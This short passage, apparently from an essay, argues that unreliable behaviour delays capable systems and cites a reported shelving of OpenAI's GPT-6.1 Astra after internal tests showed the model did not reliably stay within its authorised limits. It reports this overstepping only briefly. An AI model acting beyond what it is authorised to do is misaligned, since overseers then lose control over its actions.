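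Unreliable behaviour can also delay a very capable system, as it did with self-driving cars. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.
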